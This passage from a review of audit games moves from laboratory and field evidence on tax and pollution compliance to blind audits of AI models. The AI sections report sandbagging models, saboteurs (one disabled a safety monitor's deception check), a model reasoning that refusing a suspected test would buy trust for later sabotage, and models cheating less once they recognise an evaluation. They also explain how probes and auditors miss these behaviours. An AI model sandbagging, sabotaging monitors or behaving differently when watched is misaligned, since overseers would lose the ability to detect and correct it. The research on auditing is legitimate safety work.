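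In the treatment with an audit probability of 0.4, lying earned €2 more than honesty on average, yet players told the truth 39% of the time. Quantal response equilibrium can match that figure with λ = 0.22 per euro. But the same λ predicts that players with a low income would falsely claim a high one 10% of the time, even though doing so costs them €10. They did so less than 1% of the time. Payoff-sensitive mistakes therefore explain only part of the honesty. In this treatment, players who felt obliged to comply lied less, and there was weaker evidence that risk-averse players did too. Some players thus resembled the honest taxpayers in Graetz and colleagues' model, though risk aversion and a sense of obligation can lead to the same behavior.

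Tan and Yim found that, with a fixed number of audits, players caught lying were less likely to lie the next time they had a high income. They found no significant change with a fixed audit probability. A player who knows the probability learns nothing from being caught, but one who knows only the number of audits may conclude that fewer others are lying than expected.

Tan and Yim, like Kamijo and colleagues, used a computer as the inspector. Tan and Yim explain that unpredictable choices by human auditors would have made their treatments hard to compare. The computer always carries out the announced policy, so these experiments test how taxpayers respond to a committed inspector. They do not test whether an uncommitted inspector would audit at the rate that keeps bluffers indifferent, or whether the number of bluffs would stay the same if more players became strategic. Turocy's classroom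 poker game comes closer to testing these questions because people decided whether to call. In that game, bluffing stayed near its equilibrium rate only when he displayed the odds.

### Environmental inspections

An environmental regulator usually inspects the same firms many times, so it can base future inspections on past results. Tan and Yim summarise two experiments on such rules. Under a rule Winston Harrington proposed in 1988, a firm caught violating faces more inspections and higher fines later. Cason and Gangadharan (2006) found that people responded to this rule broadly as predicted. Clark, Friesen and Muller (2004) found that purely random inspections deterred more violations than Harrington's rule or a similar one by Lana Friesen, but required more inspections. Which rule is better therefore depends on what an inspection costs relative to the harm it prevents.

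An Indonesian experiment, *Deterrence Effects of Fine and Non-Fine Penalties* (2021), found that fines deterred violations more than other penalties did, and that the presence of inspections and penalties mattered more than their size. The second finding may be compatible with the large effect of a heavier penalty in the Leipzig experiment, despite the apparent conflict. Once the expected penalty exceeds the gain from a violation, a party that cares only about money has no reason to respond to a further increase. In Leipzig, the heavier penalty raised the expected penalty from below the gain from theft to above it.

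### Language models as players

Researchers can now run audit games with language models in both roles. In *Toward Explanatory Equilibrium*, Bańka and Chudziak (2026) had OpenAI's GPT-4.1 play both a trader, who knows the purpose and risk of a proposed trade, and a risk manager, who approves or rejects it. The trader attaches claims that the risk manager can check against the truth. If the trader gains *V* from an approval and loses *L* when an audit exposes a false claim, the trader no longer expects to gain by lying once the chance of detection reaches *V*/(*V* + *L*), ignoring the small effort of writing an explanation. The table shows the results with an audit rate of 30%.

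| *V* and *L* | Chance of detection needed to deter lying | Audits that failed | Approved trades that broke the limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 33% | 20% | 0.2% |
| 2 and 1 | 67% | 20% | 0.4% |
| 1 and 4 | 20% | 17% | 0.0% |

With the payoffs in the first two rows, a payoff-maximising trader would lie whenever it had a forbidden trade to hide, but with those in the third row it would never lie. GPT-4.1 behaved almost identically in all three. Bańka and Chudziak interpret the low rate of bad approvals as evidence that audits deter deception. But in their main test, the rate was also below 1% without audits, so there was little deception to deter. By design, about half of the trades were close to the limits but permitted, and the risk manager rejected doubtful trades that came without checkable claims.

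In the experiment, checking one claim per audit also kept bad approvals as rare as checking all four. None of the short audits failed, while 26% of the full ones did. The low rate of bad approvals is only weak evidence for short audits, because a trader that rarely tries to get a forbidden trade approved will look equally safe under any audit policy.

These results may not carry over to people or firms. A language model earns nothing from the game, and its reluctance to lie may come from its training rather than from the payoffs in its instructions. Bańka and Chudziak acknowledge that the wording of the instructions and the choice of model could change the outcome. The 1,000 episodes in each setting all came from one model, so they are more like asking one person 1,000 times than asking 1,000 people. The experiment is also limited as evidence about AI systems, because it tested only a model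 with no known motive to deceive, whereas blind audits use models that researchers have given something to hide.

### From students to firms

The strength of all these experiments is that the researcher changes one known quantity and observes the effect. When Tan and Yim raised the share of high incomes from 50% to 90% and kept the number of audits fixed, the rate of lying fell from 57% to 34%. A tax office that compared a rich district with a poor one could not separate this effect from the effects of differences in accountants, occupations or attitudes.

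Whether the equilibrium is pure or mixed depends on the share of strategic players, which an experimenter cannot set because players bring their own attitudes. In the experiment by Kamijo and colleagues, those who thought tax audits were necessary reported more of their income. The share of honest students in Kochi or Tilburg is a poor guide to the share of honest chemical plants or AI developers. Experimenters also tell players the audit policy and how common each type is, while a real firm has to guess the audit policy and a real inspector has to guess how common each type is. Professional inspectors and corporate lawyers may handle such guesses better than students, or may have habits that students lack.

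The size of the payoffs also matters, because in quantal response equilibrium larger payoffs make mistakes more costly and therefore rarer. Players in Tilburg earned about €16 for an hour, and those in Kochi about $19 for 90 minutes. If every payoff in the Leipzig game were 100 times larger and λ stayed at 0.1 per point, the heavier penalty would reduce theft by only 3 percentage points instead of 21. The paradox about fines could therefore describe large firms and well-funded regulators better than it describes students, if they are as sensitive to each unit of money as students are.

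## Blind audit exercises on AI models

In most of the laboratory experiments, a computer did the auditing and caught every lie. Blind audits of AI models, in which one team searches for flaws that another team has inserted, show how often auditors miss a flaw. If some of the models have no flaw, the exercise also gives a false-alarm rate, which is the share of those models that the auditors wrongly report as flawed. The plant example has so far used a false-alarm rate of zero.

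### The sandbagging game

*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes the most demanding exercise so far, run at Britain's AI Security Institute with two partners. A red team of three or four people prepared five AI models. Cedar underperformed on many tests and Oak only on hacking puzzles. The red team could switch off the underperformance, so it knew both models' real abilities. Baobab, Maple and Yew were benign, though Baobab and Maple had odd habits, such as piling up double negatives or switching languages.

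A blue team of similar size had to estimate the probability that each model was sandbagging. It was not allowed to compare the five models with each other, because a real evaluator often has only one model to examine, but it had a small reference model known to be benign. To win, it had to assign a probability of at least 90% to each of the two sandbaggers and at most 50% to every benign model, and support its accusations with clear evidence.

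In the first phase, the blue team had 160 person-hours. It read transcripts, tried different prompts and applied probes, which are simple classifiers that look for signs of deception in a model's internal activity. In the second phase, it had another 80 person-hours and could also train the models further (fine-tuning) on up to 16 correct answers per test. It received no feedback on its performance between the phases.

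| Model | Truth | Blue team's probability of sandbagging, phase 1 | Phase 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar | Sandbags on many tests | 25% | 96% |
| Oak | Sandbags on hacking puzzles | 93% | 49% |
| Baobab | Benign | 92% | 92% |
| Maple | Benign | 91% | 49% |
| Yew | Benign | 95% | 95% |

The blue team judged one of the five models correctly in the first phase and two in the second. After the first phase, it was confident that Cedar was the only model anyone should deploy. Its one correct judgment in that phase, on Oak, was partly luck. The team was more confident that Oak was sandbagging on a reasoning test, where Oak was not, than on the hacking puzzles.

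Yew was the reference model, padded to look larger. The blue team expected a larger model to do better, so it read Yew's ordinary failures as signs of sandbagging. The scoring may have inflated these figures. Only a probability of 90% or more counted as catching a sandbagger, and Taylor and colleagues think this probably led the blue team to exaggerate its confidence.

The probes had pointed to Cedar during the first phase, but they also reacted to harmless habits like Baobab's double negatives, and the blue team did not trust them enough to act on them.

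Fine-tuning changed the verdict on Cedar. After training on a single correct answer from a test, Cedar scored at least as well on that test as it did with its underperformance switched off. Taylor and colleagues later found that the same training raised Oak's score on the hacking puzzles by about 35 percentage points, but the blue team had run out of time before trying it on Oak or Yew. Training Yew would probably have made the team less suspicious of it.

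Benign models also improved, however. Baobab gained 10 points on a difficult science exam, which kept it under suspicion, and the reference model gained 10 points on some reasoning tasks. Fine-tuning is therefore better at removing sandbagging than at identifying the models that do it, and Taylor and colleagues recommend that developers use it for removal. Fine-tuning has to use the right test. Training on the science exam raised Cedar's score on the hacking puzzles by 17 points, but training on other tests had no effect on Oak's. Fine-tuning also needs correct answers, which may not exist for open-ended work such as research.

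In an earlier trial game with easier models, the blue team caught one of two sandbaggers in 40 person-hours and accused none of the three benign models. The team began making false accusations when the benign models became harder to interpret.

Taylor and colleagues give several reasons not to generalise from their results. Their sandbagging models were trained to underperform and did not have to work out when to do so. A model that reasons about when to underperform may leave more traces, or may resist fine-tuning better. Both sandbaggers in the main game came from the same original model. Ten models and one blue team are also too few to estimate a detection rate. UK AISI's *Auditing games for sandbagging detection* adds that the promising methods need deeper access than outside evaluators often get.

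### Hidden objectives and open sabotage

The sandbagging game took its format from an exercise that Samuel Marks and colleagues published in 2025, in which teams investigated a model with a secret objective. Three of the four teams discovered that the model was trying to exploit flaws in the way its training rewarded it, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026). They did better than the blue team, but their task was to say what was wrong with one flawed model. The exercise has no false-alarm rate because it included no benign decoys.

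Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, tested whether an auditor could distinguish three models that sabotaged work for their developer, Anthropic, from two benign ones. An automated agent first produced about 2,100 test transcripts from some 700 starting instructions. A researcher who does the same job in Anthropic's real audits then had two hours to judge all five models. He classified every model correctly, putting the probability of sabotage above 97% for each saboteur and below 50% for each benign model.

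The agent's own reports and average scores exposed only one of the three saboteurs. The agent had usually flagged the incriminating transcripts of the other two, but these were lost in the summary because the benign models also misbehaved in minor ways. The researcher found the other two saboteurs by reading the highest-scoring transcripts.

These saboteurs did not try to avoid detection, and some of their sabotage was blatant. When asked to repair a crashing safety monitor, one made it stop checking for deception. Treutlein and colleagues say that sabotage resembling honest mistakes would be much harder to find. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, is unsure whether current assessments alone would reliably catch a misaligned frontier model about a year from now.

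### Auditors that can start again

Human auditors cannot replay a game once they know the answer, so samples are tiny, but AI agents can replay it as often as researchers like. In Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, an agent solved the game of Marks and colleagues 13% of the time. It tended to fixate on its first idea, and pooling the findings of many agents raised the success rate to 42%. Even that rate may overstate the agents' ability, because Anthropic had used the same game to develop them.

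Sheshadri and colleagues built 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as constant flattery or a slant towards Russia's interests. An agent investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools. It made ten guesses per investigation, and one correct guess counted as success. The agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs with ordinary conversation and 58.0% with the best tool. On the hardest quarter of the models, the average success rate across tools was 22.2%, and no tool improved on ordinary conversation by more than 2.1 percentage points.

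The agent missed some flaws much more often than others. Using ordinary conversation, it recognised an excessive concern for animals in 60 of 64 runs, but a habit of deferring to mistaken users in only 17. An inspector who repeated the same audit would keep missing the same flaws. A harmless model would also do badly, because the agent has to make ten guesses about its flaws whatever it finds.

Some of the failures may be due to the models rather than the auditor. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) screened 13 AuditBench models before using them. Only seven showed their supposed behaviour in more than half of the prompts meant to trigger it, and clearly more often than an ordinary model. In *How to train your model organism* (2026), which hid biases about race, gender and age in medical models, an agent's success rose with how often a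 model expressed its bias (correlation 0.79). A value of *d* from such an exercise therefore depends heavily on how often the flawed model shows its flaw.

Other researchers fix the false-alarm rate and then measure the detection rate. In *Detecting Adversarial Fine-tuning with Auditing Agents*, Egler, Schulman and Carlini (2025) used an agent to look for customers who fine-tune a company's model for malicious purposes. The agent caught about half of them while wrongly flagging 1% of the other customers.

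*Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (2026) applies a statistical check to the pattern of test items a model passes and fails, with a threshold that flags 10% of 171 genuine models. The check flagged 28 of 31 runs in which a model underperformed on selected items, but only 11 of 31 in which a model underperformed evenly across items.

Asking a model directly takes less effort, but an innocent model may confess. In *Did you lie?* (2026), researchers asked five ordinary models 11 yes-or-no questions about sandbagging. Three answered correctly every time. Llama-3.3-70B, from which the red team made Cedar and Oak, falsely admitted to something in three answers. The smaller Llama-3.1-8B, which the blue team used as its trusted reference, did so in six.

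### When an audit is worth its false alarms

| Exercise | Flawed models caught, *d* | Innocent ones accused, *f* | *d* − *f* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sandbagging, trial game | 1 of 2 | 0 of 3 | 0.50 |
| Sandbagging, phase 1 | 1 of 2 | 3 of 3 | −0.50 |
| Sandbagging, phase 2 | 1 of 2 | 2 of 3 | −0.17 |
| Open sabotage, researcher with agent | 3 of 3 | 0 of 2 | 1.00 |
| Open sabotage, agent alone | 1 of 3 | 0 of 2 | 0.33 |
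| Malicious fine-tuning | 50% | 1% | 0.49 |
| Statistical check, selective underperformance | 90% | 10% | 0.80 |
| Statistical check, even underperformance | 35% | 10% | 0.25 |

The last column matters because an inspector has alternatives to auditing. Return to the plants, and suppose that a wrongly accused plant has to install a safeguard it does not need, and that the inspector counts the wasted 30 as a loss. If μ is the probability that a plant declaring itself safe is hazardous, an audit is worth

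50*d*μ − 30*f*(1 − μ) − 10.

The inspector could instead do nothing, which is worth 0, or demand a safeguard from every plant without an audit, which is worth 50μ − 30(1 − μ). Both alternatives are worth 0 at μ = 0.375, where an audit has the largest advantage over the better of the two. The audit is worth 18.75(*d* − *f*) − 10 at that point, so it beats them only if *d* − *f* is above 0.53.

In the table, only the researcher with the agent and the statistical check for selective underperformance pass. With these payoffs, auditing by any of the other methods is never justified, whatever the share of hazardous plants. The inspector should leave everyone alone if hazardous plants are rare and demand safeguards from everyone if they are common. The recommendation to fine-tune models against sandbagging without first establishing which ones sandbag follows the same logic.

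This calculation takes the plants' behaviour as given, and an audit might still be worthwhile if it deterred lies. But deterrence requires a *d* of at least 0.6 in the running example, and the sandbagging game produced 0.5. The game's false alarms would also give safe plants a reason to lie. Suppose the inspector audits every declaration of "safe" with the accuracy of the first phase, and an accused plant loses 50, guilty or not. Both types of plant would then do better to lie, because a safe plant loses 50 by telling the truth and 30 by calling itself hazardous, while a hazardous plant loses 30 by telling the truth and 25 by bluffing.

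Innocent parties bear most of the cost when the false-alarm rate *f* is high. Auditing 300 safe plants costs the inspector 3,000. At the first phase's rate, all 300 plants would also install needless safeguards, costing them 9,000. That cost would fall to 900 at a rate of 10% and 90 at 1%. Even a 1% rate can produce many false accusations for each correct one if the guilty are rare. If one customer in 1,000 is malicious, Egler and colleagues' agent would accuse about 20 innocent customers for each malicious one it caught.

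The samples are too small for precise estimates. One catch in two attempts gives a 95% confidence interval for the detection rate of about 1% to 99%. An auditor who catches only half of all saboteurs would catch three out of three one time in eight. Three false accusations out of three suggest a false-alarm rate of at least 29% for decoys as confusing as these. Real developers' models may be less confusing, because nobody picked them to mislead an auditor.

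### Models that notice the test

In the exercise by Treutlein and colleagues, one of the saboteurs considered in its private reasoning whether an improper request was a test. It reasoned that, if so, refusing might earn it trust and more freedom for sabotage later, and it refused. The auditor could read this reasoning, but a model that recognised the audit without writing that down might have passed.

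Developers and institutes now measure how often models notice that they are being tested. In the *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, a preview version of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 mentioned that it might be in a test in 12.7% of cases, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 did so in 26.5%. Both could distinguish tests from real use when prompted to try. Chow (2026) reports in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* that a research lab saw the evaluation awareness of Chinese models rise from almost nothing to near the American level in a few months.

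OpenAI reports higher figures. Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) describes a study of whether six models respected warnings in a safety test and in comparable real programming work. The models mentioned being in a test in 57.0–83.7% of test cases and 4.6–23.5% of real ones. A model that doesn't mention a test could therefore still be in one. According to the theory of testing, a misaligned system will reveal itself only if there is this kind of overlap.

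Anthropic also looks for awareness that a model does not voice. A judge scores readings of the model's internal activity from 1 to 10, and a score of 6 or more means that the model treated the situation as a test and let this shape a real choice. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, quotes the results from Anthropic's own report on Claude Mythos 5.2:

| Model | Audit transcripts scored 6 or higher |
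|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 32% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 35% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 36% |
| Claude Mythos 5.2 | 43% |

These percentages are not comparable with OpenAI's, which count spoken suspicion whether or not it changes anything. Anthropic's measures can also disagree with each other. Thezvi points out in *Claude Opus 4.8* that one measure showed more awareness in that model than in earlier ones, while another showed less. Kumari reports in *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable* that Anthropic concedes its models may recognise tests more consistently than it can tell.

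An auditor needs to know how awareness changes a model's behaviour more than how common it is, and cheema complains that Anthropic says almost nothing about this for Mythos 5.2. A small outside experiment suggests that the effect can be large. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave two Anthropic models a task that tempted them to cheat. When the instructions also said that the task belonged to a benchmark of agents' behaviour, Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34% of runs to 7%, while that of its predecessor, Fable 5.1, fell only from 57% to 53%. peralice calls the work very tentative, since it took only a couple of days and these figures cover one task.

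If the figures for Fable 5.2 held generally, an auditor would need more runs to make up for the difference in cheating rates. Ten independent runs would catch at least one instance 98% of the time at a cheating rate of 34%, but only 52% of the time at 7%. At the lower rate, the auditor would need nearly 60 runs to reach 98%.

OpenAI's study found the opposite effect. All six models respected warnings less often in the test than in real work, by 10 to 37 percentage points, apparently because many misjudged what the test was about. Those that correctly guessed it was about respecting warnings succeeded 61.3% of the time, compared with 22.8% for those that thought they should be resisting malicious instructions. The researchers warn that their test cases and real cases match only roughly. But if their findings are right, evaluation awareness can produce false alarms as well as missed violations,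 and a developer whose model behaves well with customers could fail an audit.

More realistic tests should reduce both errors. Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger (2026), in *Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources*, gave an auditing agent the instructions, tools and code from real deployments. The average score on their measure of how well audit transcripts pass for real ones rose from 4.6% to 32.8%. The rate at which the models cheated did not change significantly, so the artificial tests had apparently not hidden much cheating by these models.

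## Field evidence from taxpayers, factories and car makers

In a blind audit, the red team knows which AI models are flawed because it made them, but nobody knows this about a real tax return or factory chimney. Most of the researchers discussed here therefore randomly chose which taxpayers or factories would get an audit, a warning letter or a better-paid auditor, and compared them with the rest.

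### What taxpayers are able to hide

*Unwilling or Unable to Cheat?* (Kleven, Knudsen and colleagues, 2011) studied a representative sample of over 40,000 Danish taxpayers. The tax authority thoroughly audited a random half of them and chose not to audit the rest. The next year it sent letters to randomly chosen people in both groups. It told some that they would certainly be audited, and others that it would audit half of the people who received the same letter.

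The audits showed that people had failed to declare roughly 40% of the income that no third party reported, but well under 1% of the income that an employer or bank had also reported to the authority. Since third parties report most Danish income, the total shortfall was only about 2%. Past audits and warning letters both raised the income that people reported themselves, but had no effect on income reported by third parties.

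In the audit game, an employer's report reveals the taxpayer's type before the taxpayer declares anything. A computer can then catch a false return by comparing two numbers, so the audit cost *c* is close to zero and the detection probability *d* is close to one. This makes it hard to estimate *p*, the share of strategic taxpayers, from overall compliance, because someone who declares all their wages may be honest or may have had no chance to cheat. Evidence about *p* has to come from taxpayers with income they could hide.

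Kleven and colleagues also found that higher marginal tax rates slightly increase evasion. In the model of Graetz and colleagues, higher taxes reduce evasion because the authority audits more when there is more tax to recover. The two results do not quite contradict each other, because the Danish study compares people on either side of a tax threshold, whom the authority may treat alike.

A smaller American experiment produced a result that the audit game does not predict. In 1995, 1,724 randomly selected taxpayers in Minnesota learned by letter that their next returns would be "closely examined". Blumenthal, Christian and Slemrod, in *Taxpayer response to an increased probability of audit*, report that people with low and middle incomes then paid more tax than a control group. The effect was much stronger among people with more opportunity to evade. It was not statistically significant among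 those who had no farm or self-employment income and did not pay estimated tax, the instalments people owe on income without tax withheld.

But among people with high incomes, those who received the letter reported much less income than the control group. In *The Determinants of Income Tax Compliance*, Blumenthal and colleagues (1998) suggest that these taxpayers regard an audit as a negotiation. If so, opening with a low figure may help them. The models assume that an audit either uncovers the true income or misses it, but a rich person's true income may be open to argument, and the outcome of the audit may then depend on what the taxpayer first declared. The letter may also have led some recipients to consult better advisers, who found legal deductions.

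### Random audits as a measuring instrument

A tax authority that audits only suspicious returns learns little about the rest, so the American IRS also audits a random sample, as it did for tax year 1988. Its later estimates resemble the Danish ones, with people failing to report about 1% of wages, which employers report and withhold tax from, but about 55% of income that nobody else reports.

Random selection makes the audited returns representative, but the audits can still miss false declarations. Suppose the plant inspector audits 400 randomly chosen declarations of "safe" and finds 40 to be false. The true share of false declarations is about 10% if audits catch every one, but about 20% if they catch half. The audits measure only the product of this share and *d*, the probability that an audit catches a false declaration, so the inspector needs separate evidence about *d* to estimate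 the share.

For income that no third party had reported, the IRS long multiplied the unreported amount its research auditors found by 3.28 to account for what they missed. This implies that the auditors found only about 30% of the unreported income. If audits of plants missed as much, no audit rate could deter bluffing in the running example, where deterrence requires *d* to be at least 0.6. The comparison is loose because the IRS figure is a share of money, not of taxpayers.

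Even perfect random audits cannot separate the share of strategic plants from how often those plants lie. In the mixed equilibrium, the number of false declarations does not depend on how many plants are strategic, so a random sample would look the same whatever their share.

Random audits are most useful to an inspector who would otherwise audit nobody. At *p* = 0.2, one in six declarations of "safe" is false, and an audit costs more than the harm it averts on average. But an inspector who stops auditing will not notice if *p* later rises. Auditing 300 of these declarations at random would cost 3,000 and avert harm of 2,500, so the inspector could monitor the industry for a net cost of 500.

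### Auditors whom the factories choose

Since 1996, factories with high pollution potential in the Indian state of Gujarat have had to submit a yearly report from a private environmental auditor. Each factory chose and paid its own auditor. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, found that factories paid about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, although measuring pollution at a typical textile plant would have cost about 40,000. Some auditors had apparently not taken the measurements.

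The experiment covered 473 plants over two years. In a randomly chosen half, the researchers changed four things:

- They assigned auditors to plants at random.
- They paid auditors a flat 45,000 rupees from a central fund.
- They sent engineers to repeat a random 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks and without warning.
- In the second year, they paid the most accurate half of the auditors 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

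The difference of 17,500 rupees was more than the price of the cheapest audits on the old market, which auditors and plants estimated at 10,000 to 15,000 rupees.

Engineers also repeated readings in the control group, where auditors had not been warned that this might happen. For soot and dust from boilers, control auditors reported 7% of plants above the legal limit, while the engineers found 59% above it. Nearly three quarters of the auditors' readings fell just below the limit, compared with 19% of the engineers'.

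The results across all pollutants allow a rough estimate of *d*, if auditors never reported a clean reading as a violation.

| | Plant chooses and pays auditor | Reformed system |
|---|---|---|
| Readings above the limit, according to the engineers | 44% | 39% |
| Readings above the limit, according to the auditors | 16% | 33% |
| Implied detection probability *d* | 0.35 | 0.86 |

In the plant example, this change would make deterrence possible. At *d* = 0.35, a hazardous plant gains by bluffing even if an audit is certain, but at *d* = 0.86 an audit rate of 70% is enough to deter it. In Gujarat, pollution six months after the last audits was 0.21 standard deviations lower in the treatment group than in the control group, and most of the reduction came from the dirtiest plants. These plants risked the most from an accurate report, because the regulator reserves its harshest penalties for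 readings far above the limit.

Some audit firms worked under both systems at once. Duflo and colleagues found that the same firm reported higher pollution under the reformed rules, so the improvement did not come from hiring more honest auditors. The random checks also gave the authority a way to discover what auditors miss, which Bova and colleagues' vigilant payments require. But the experiment tested the four changes together, so it cannot show how much each contributed. There is some non-experimental evidence that the accuracy bonus helped. A grant report republished on the website Grantome says that Gujarat later began to assign all third-party pollution auditors at random and pay them centrally.

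### Random and informed inspections

Gujarat's regulator also sends its own inspectors, and the same research team tested whether more visits would help. In *The Value of Regulatory Discretion*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2018) studied 960 plants, including the 473 in the auditor experiment, and randomly assigned half of them to receive extra inspections. According to a summary of the same title by J-PAL, the research network that worked on the project, these plants were guaranteed one visit in the first quarter of each year and had a 66% chance of another in each later quarter, or about three visits a year. Before the experiment, plants had received about 1.2 visits a year.

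Doubling the number of inspections did little to increase compliance with pollution limits. According to the *Supplement to "The Value of Regulatory Discretion"* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2018), about 60% of pollution readings were within the limits at plants that got neither extra inspections nor a letter reminding them of their legal duties. Extra inspections alone raised this share by about 2.5 percentage points, with a standard error nearly as large. The letters had no significant effect. Microeconomic Insights' *More Precise Regulation can Lower Pollution in India* reports that the extra inspections mainly moved plants from just above the limit to just below it.

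Plants had already installed the required equipment, and running it would have cut pollution sharply, but they often left it off because a typical violator had little to fear. The regulator could close a plant or disconnect its electricity but seldom did. Judging by the supplement's figures, it took no further action about 70% of the time even after a reading more than five times the limit. In the audit game, a plant that is caught always pays a penalty. If it usually pays nothing, a higher audit rate gives it little reason to comply.

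The regulator did punish extreme polluters, but it already visited those plants often, so extra inspections had little chance of finding more of them. When the regulator chose which plants to inspect, half of all plants received less than one inspection a year, while those it expected to be dirtiest could receive ten. Duflo and colleagues used the experiment to estimate a model of the regulator's choices, then simulated other policies. In the simulations, inspections that the regulator targeted reduced pollution three times as much as the same number of random ones, even though its information about pollution was poor.

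A plant inspector with a similar advantage would face a trade-off. Suppose 625 plants declare themselves safe, 125 of them falsely, and the inspector can carry out 100 audits. Random audits would find 20 false declarations. If the inspector has a watch list of 125 plants, 75 of which declared falsely, 100 audits from the list would find 60. But the other 500 plants would face no audits, and any strategic plant that knew it was not on the list could bluff safely. The inspector would also stop learning about plants outside the list, so would not notice if it became outdated.

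This is consistent with Border and Sobel's case for random audits, which concerns people who make the same report and look alike to the inspector. An inspector can audit suspicious plants at a high random rate and the others at a lower one. The experiment in Gujarat tested extra inspections assigned without using what the regulator knew, and the simulation estimates the value of that knowledge.

But the three-to-one advantage comes from a model and depends on the regulator trying to reduce pollution. An inspector who took bribes could use the same discretion to protect the worst polluters.

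### Cars that recognised the test

Volkswagen's engineers went further than the auditors in Gujarat by making cars that produced genuine low readings whenever regulators tested them. American regulators tested new cars on rollers in a laboratory, at speeds set by a published schedule. From the 2009 model year, Volkswagen fitted its American diesel cars with software that tracked steering wheel position, speed, engine running time and air pressure. When these matched a test, the car ran its pollution controls fully. On the road it reduced them and emitted up to 40 times the legal limit of nitrogen oxides, according to the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA).

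The International Council on Clean Transportation, a research organisation, discovered the gap while trying to show European regulators that diesel cars could meet strict American limits. It commissioned engineers at West Virginia University to measure three cars' emissions on the road with portable equipment. The engineers reported in May 2014 that one Volkswagen emitted 15 to 35 times the limit and another 5 to 20 times, while a BMW mostly kept within it.

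California's air regulator and the EPA asked Volkswagen for an explanation. The company blamed technical faults and recalled cars for a software update in December 2014. The Californian regulator then tested updated cars and still found excessive emissions. Volkswagen admitted the deception in September 2015, about seven years after the first of these cars went on sale. When it pleaded guilty in the United States in 2017, it also admitted that its engineers had used a software update to make the cars better at recognising tests.

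The deception involved about 11 million cars worldwide and had cost Volkswagen more than €30 billion by 2020, or about €2,700 per car. Because the same deception was built into every car, a few road measurements exposed the whole fleet. Testing one AI model could likewise reveal a flaw in every copy.

More laboratory tests would not have helped, because the cars would have passed them all. Chen and colleagues reach the same conclusion about an AI system that always detects when it is being tested. The road measurements worked because they gave the software the same cues as ordinary driving. The European Union added road tests to its approval process for new car models in 2017.

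Polluters can also respond to a known schedule without any software. Many American air monitors operate only every sixth day, on a calendar that the EPA publishes. In *Unwatched Pollution* (2021), the economist Eric Zou used satellite data to compare monitored and unmonitored days, and found 1.6% less particle pollution on the monitored ones. The satellite also picks up pollution from sources that ignore the calendar, so any plants that follow it must have changed their emissions by more than the average suggests.

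Auditors in Gujarat also scheduled their visits in advance. Duflo and colleagues point out that a plant could run its filters or reduce its boiler load just for the visit, and they expect this to be more common under the reformed system. A plant has no need to do so if its auditor will write a favourable report anyway. Making auditors honest may therefore lead some plants that used to buy false reports to cut their pollution only on the day of the audit, unless visits are unannounced.

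Continuous monitors that send readings directly to the regulator would track a plant's pollution every day. Microeconomic Insights notes that inspectors currently judge a plant's pollution for a whole year from a couple of spot checks lasting about half an hour each. But India's legal pollution limits were written for these manual measurements, so it is unclear whether a regulator could punish a plant based on continuous readings.

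### Where the field and the laboratory disagree

According to an article in Tax Notes, laboratory studies consistently find that a higher risk of an audit improves compliance, while the Minnesota experiment found no uniform effect. The results probably differ because of what happens after someone is selected for an audit. In most of the laboratory games, the computer had a record of the player's true income and deducted the fine at once. Minnesota's richest taxpayers may have expected to negotiate, and the owner of a plant in Gujarat could expect most violations to go unpunished. Laboratory results about the audit rate therefore apply best where audits are accurate and penalties are automatic.

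The laboratory and field evidence also seem to conflict over targeting. In the laboratory experiment by Clark, Friesen and Muller, random inspections deterred more violations than rules based on a firm's record, whereas targeted inspections did better in Gujarat. But the laboratory experiment also had more inspections under the random rule, while the Gujarat simulation held the number fixed.

Undetected violations limit every comparison that relies on audit results or tax returns. In a laboratory experiment, Kasper and Alm found that players became more compliant after audits that uncovered much of their hidden income, and less compliant after audits that missed it. Relatively compliant players responded most. In Denmark, audits raised self-reported income in the following year on average. Some people may have hidden more after learning that auditors had missed something, but the researchers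 could not identify them because the data do not include missed income. In Gujarat, researchers partly solved this problem by measuring pollution themselves, which is easier than finding hidden cash income.

Field researchers also rarely know what the regulated parties believed. A letter that threatens an audit changes behaviour only if it raises the recipient's estimate of the risk, and two people who receive the same letter may start from very different estimates. A factory that sees three inspectors in a year instead of one cannot tell whether the policy has changed or it was unlucky. The record of Volkswagen's behaviour is consistent with a belief that nobody would measure its cars' emissions on the road, but also with a failure to weigh the risk at all.

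None of these field experiments tested the paradox about fines. A test would have to change the fine and let inspectors adjust their audit rate in response. The Denmark and Minnesota experiments changed the threat of an audit, and in the Gujarat inspection experiment the researchers set the number of extra visits. The results show how taxpayers and factories respond to an inspector whose policy is set in advance, but provide little evidence about the equilibrium that would follow if the inspector could respond.

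## Audit rules for AI developers and how they have been used

Two laws now provide for outside audits of AI developers. Illinois will require an audit every year, while the European Union lets its regulator decide whether to hold one. Other American rules rely on what developers publish or promise.

### What the rules require

The EU's AI Act gives its audit power to the AI Office, a part of the European Commission. Under *Article 92*, the office may evaluate a general-purpose AI model, the kind that powers chatbots and agents, for either of two reasons: to judge whether the developer obeys the law when its answers to the office's questions are not enough, or to investigate a risk on a European scale, for instance after a warning from the office's scientific panel. A request for access must state the reasons and set a deadline, so the developer knows that the evaluation is coming.

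The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), adopted in July, allows evaluators to access everything that the developer's own employees can. This includes the model's weights, the numbers that training produces and that determine how the model behaves. The Commission may also make the developer switch off logs that would record what the evaluators do, which keeps the tests secret, as in the model of Truong and colleagues. The Commission appoints any outside experts and considers whether they have had contracts with a developer in at least the previous 12 months. The developer can object to an expert.

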